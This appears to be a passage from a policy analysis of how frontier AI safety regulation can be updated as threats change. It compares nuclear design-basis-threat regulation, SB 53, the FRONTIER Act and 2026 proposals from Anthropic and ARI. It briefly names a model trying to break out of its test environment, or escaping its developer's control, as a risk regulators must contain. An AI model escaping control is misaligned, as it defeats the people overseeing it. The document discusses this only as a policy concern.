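A regulator can also specify the threat and let each company work out the defences. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this for power plants with its *design basis threat*, a description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. The public version includes well-trained, armed people willing to die, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The number of attackers and details of their weapons are secret. Each plant plans its own defence and faces a mock attack at least once every three years.

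If intelligence agencies find that terrorists have a new weapon, the Commission can add it to the threat description, and every plant must check whether its defences still work. A plant whose defences are already strong enough need not change anything. This avoids imposing a list of controls that suits some sites and not others, which American pipeline operators complained about after the Colonial attack.

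Mandated safeguards can lag behind changes in threats. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered interim security measures at nuclear power plants in February 2002. In April 2003 it revised the design basis threat, which describes the attack that plants must be able to defend against. Plants had until October 2004, three years after the attacks, to comply with the revision.

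The description can also reflect what the industry is willing to pay for. In 2006, the Government Accountability Office found that the Commission's staff had removed some weapons from a draft revision after the nuclear industry objected. The staff said further analysis of the intelligence had changed their minds, but the auditors thought the process made it look as if the industry's view of what was feasible had decided the matter. Since the details are secret, outsiders can't easily tell which account is right.

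For AI, a regulator could name the attackers who must not be able to steal a model's weights, perhaps using RAND's five security levels. Developers now name the attackers themselves, even under the EU's Code of Practice. Government agencies may know more than developers about who is trying to steal the weights, and they would not benefit from defining "insider" in a way that makes the standard easier to meet.

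Regulators would still have to decide what to do about attackers whom no company can stop. American nuclear plants don't have to defend against attacks by foreign states, because that is the government's job. If an AI regulator required companies to defend against the strongest state hackers, it could repeat Anthropic's experience with a requirement that nobody expected to meet. If it didn't, it would need to explain who else would protect model weights from those hackers.

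The design works better against theft and misuse than against harm by a model acting on its own. A regulator could describe a model that tries to break out of its test environment and require developers to contain it, but the description would depend on what the newest model could do, which the developer would usually know before the regulator.

### Principles now, detailed rules later

A regulator that doesn't yet know which safeguards work can begin with broad duties and add detail as it learns. Schuett and colleagues recommended this for frontier AI in 2024. Lawmakers would require developers to follow high-level principles, such as keeping their systems safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely supervise how developers apply the principles, while the government urgently built up expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time, faster for some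 safety practices than for others.

The recommendation depends on seven assumptions. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that many safety practices are new. They also assume that developers are best placed to invent better practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. They expect regulators to have limited expertise and information, but to be better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. Finally, they assume that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. Schuett and colleagues say that relying more on rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

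Some of the assumptions are already less true for particular safeguards, such as isolating hacking tests or requiring two people to approve access to weights. A regulator could write rules for those now. The broad approach is still better for deciding whether a model has hidden abilities, where the methods are still changing.

The assumption about regulators is the most doubtful. Finding a flaw in someone else's safety argument is often easier than writing a good rule for every company, but it still takes people who understand the tests, and Schuett and colleagues expect regulators to have few of them at first. If a government passes the principles and never hires the experts, each developer will decide for itself what "safe and secure" means. The same can happen if nobody sets a date for turning the principles into rules.

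California's SB 53 is one attempt to gather evidence before writing more detailed rules. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench bad policies and acting too late leaves people exposed. SB 53 lets developers design their own practices but requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use in later laws. Ziosi and colleagues want government bodies to check the companies' claims. They think California still has to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure it learns of serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

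A broad duty can also stay in force after detailed rules arrive. Australia's review of the OpenAI incident recommended considering criminal law reform, including a possible "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the offence would apply when a company's model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. As better safeguards become common, a court could expect more of a "reasonable" developer without any change in the law, but the developer would learn exactly what was reasonable only after the harm.

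The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would leave much of the detail to licensed private organisations. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this model and supports the bill, explains that the law would set a single standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Competing licensed organisations would check whether developers met it and could improve their methods without waiting for Congress. The government could revoke the licence of an organisation whose work proved unreliable.

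This could make updates fast, since a verifier could start testing for a new jailbreak within days. But if developers can choose among verifiers, the verifiers could end up competing on leniency. The government might also discover a weak method only after something had gone wrong. Fathom wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies close gaps early, instead of only when a catastrophe is imminent.

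### What the proposals of 2026 would change

The proposals differ most in what a government could do if the existing rules did not cover a danger. The table compares them with the current version of SB 53.

| | Who could update the rules | How the government could stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | An agency would review at least yearly which developers are covered, and could help keep guidance current | Under the draft, the Commerce Department would ask a federal judge |
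| ARI's blueprint | A federal regulator would revise minimum standards and the compute threshold on a fixed cycle | Senior officials could issue a 72-hour order, which a court could extend |
| Australia's plan | The government has promised updated standards but not yet published a draft law | Not yet settled |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations | The act gives no such power |

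Law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describes Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the proposals in the June framework. Under the draft, the government could block only a model that foreseeably and imminently threatened to kill or seriously injure over 50 people or to do over $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The framework lists automated AI research as a fourth risk, but the draft does not make it a ground for blocking a model.

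CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent danger. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

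In the June framework, Anthropic also offers lawmakers an option that would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could seek a remedy only if a required report or evaluation was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. If the developer and the evaluator both missed a new threat despite a proper evaluation, the agency would have no grounds to act. ARI, by contrast, would let private organisations help check whether developers follow their frameworks, but only the government could decide whether those frameworks meet the federal standards.

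Anthropic has reason to fear broad government discretion. CNA reports that the US government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, and ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases on unspecified criteria. A company whose models might be blocked has an interest in keeping the government's power narrow, but that doesn't make its worry about arbitrary decisions wrong. ARI proposes writing the criteria into law and having a court review emergency orders within days.

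Both proposals begin with a compute threshold. Anthropic's would cover developers of models that need more than 10²⁵ operations to train, if those developers earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. ARI's would start at 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million in yearly training costs. Anthropic and ARI both expect to need a test based on capabilities later. Until then, neither rule would cover a developer whose largest model was DeepSeek-V3.2, if Epoch's compute estimate is right.

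Anthropic would require risk reports every six months at first and more often if AI progress speeds up. ARI has a separate plan in case AI starts to improve itself faster than a regulator can revise its standards. Under this plan, developers would tell the government every quarter how much of their AI research they had automated, including the share of computing power that autonomous work used, and would report any material change within four business days. These reports could give officials a reason to hold the next review early, but would not update safeguards by themselves.

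States can also respond if federal updates stall. ARI would leave them free to set stricter rules. Anthropic's framework would let Congress override state laws only in specific areas, and only if the federal system were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. CNA reports that the draft bill would override certain state laws, including California's. If Congress passed it and then let the federal rules fall behind, California might be unable to compensate with its own laws.

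Australia plans a new regulator to enforce its standards, with the Australian AI Safety Institute as technical adviser. Piper Alderman notes that the government has not settled the penalties or the law's start date. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that a new Office of AI will draft the standards and that parliament should receive the legislation in early 2027. That would be at least six months after the June break-in, and parliament would still have to debate the law.

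### Making rules harder to loosen than to tighten

The main objection to any fast updating procedure is that a government can also use it to weaken safeguards. A regulator that can tighten the filter rule in a month can abolish it just as quickly, perhaps after a change of government or a warning from developers that foreign rivals are catching up. Anthropic narrowed its own security standard eight days before announcing that it had applied the standard. Removing safeguards written into a statute takes a public vote in the legislature.

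Lawmakers can reduce this danger by making rules harder to loosen than to tighten. A regulator might tighten a rule immediately on reasonable evidence of a new threat. It could loosen one only after publishing evidence that the risk would not rise, inviting objections, waiting 90 days and getting approval from a separate body. ARI's minimum standard is a strict version of this idea, since the level of protection could never fall. Its regulator could also add a category of risk but not remove one that Congress had written into the law.

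Requirements for evidence, a vote or public notice apply only when somebody wants to change a rule, but an unchanged rule also gets weaker as the threat grows. A regulator could address this by tightening the rule automatically unless it finds that the extra protection is unnecessary. For example, each year it could halve the share of harmful attempts that a filter may let through, from 10% to 5% and then 2.5%. This would keep the risk level if it would otherwise double every year. If the risk grew more slowly, the filter would refuse more and more harmless requests for little benefit, and after a few years the limit might be too strict for any developer to meet.

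Mistakes also last longer when a rule is hard to loosen. Organisations kept the mistaken practice of forcing people to change their passwords regularly for decades, even though no law prevented them from stopping. Developers that expect a new safeguard to be permanent will fight harder against it, and a careful regulator may put off a precaution that it can't easily reverse.

Suppose a regulator sees a one-in-five chance that a new jailbreak is dangerous, and three months of tests will settle the question. Restricting the affected models would cost developers $10 million a month, or $30 million while the tests ran. If repealing the restriction took five years, developers would face a four-in-five chance of losing $600 million to a false alarm, so the regulator might prefer to wait for the results and leave the public unprotected for three months. It would have less reason to wait if emergency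 restrictions expired after, say, six months unless the tests confirmed the danger, and if the stricter conditions for loosening safeguards applied only after that confirmation.
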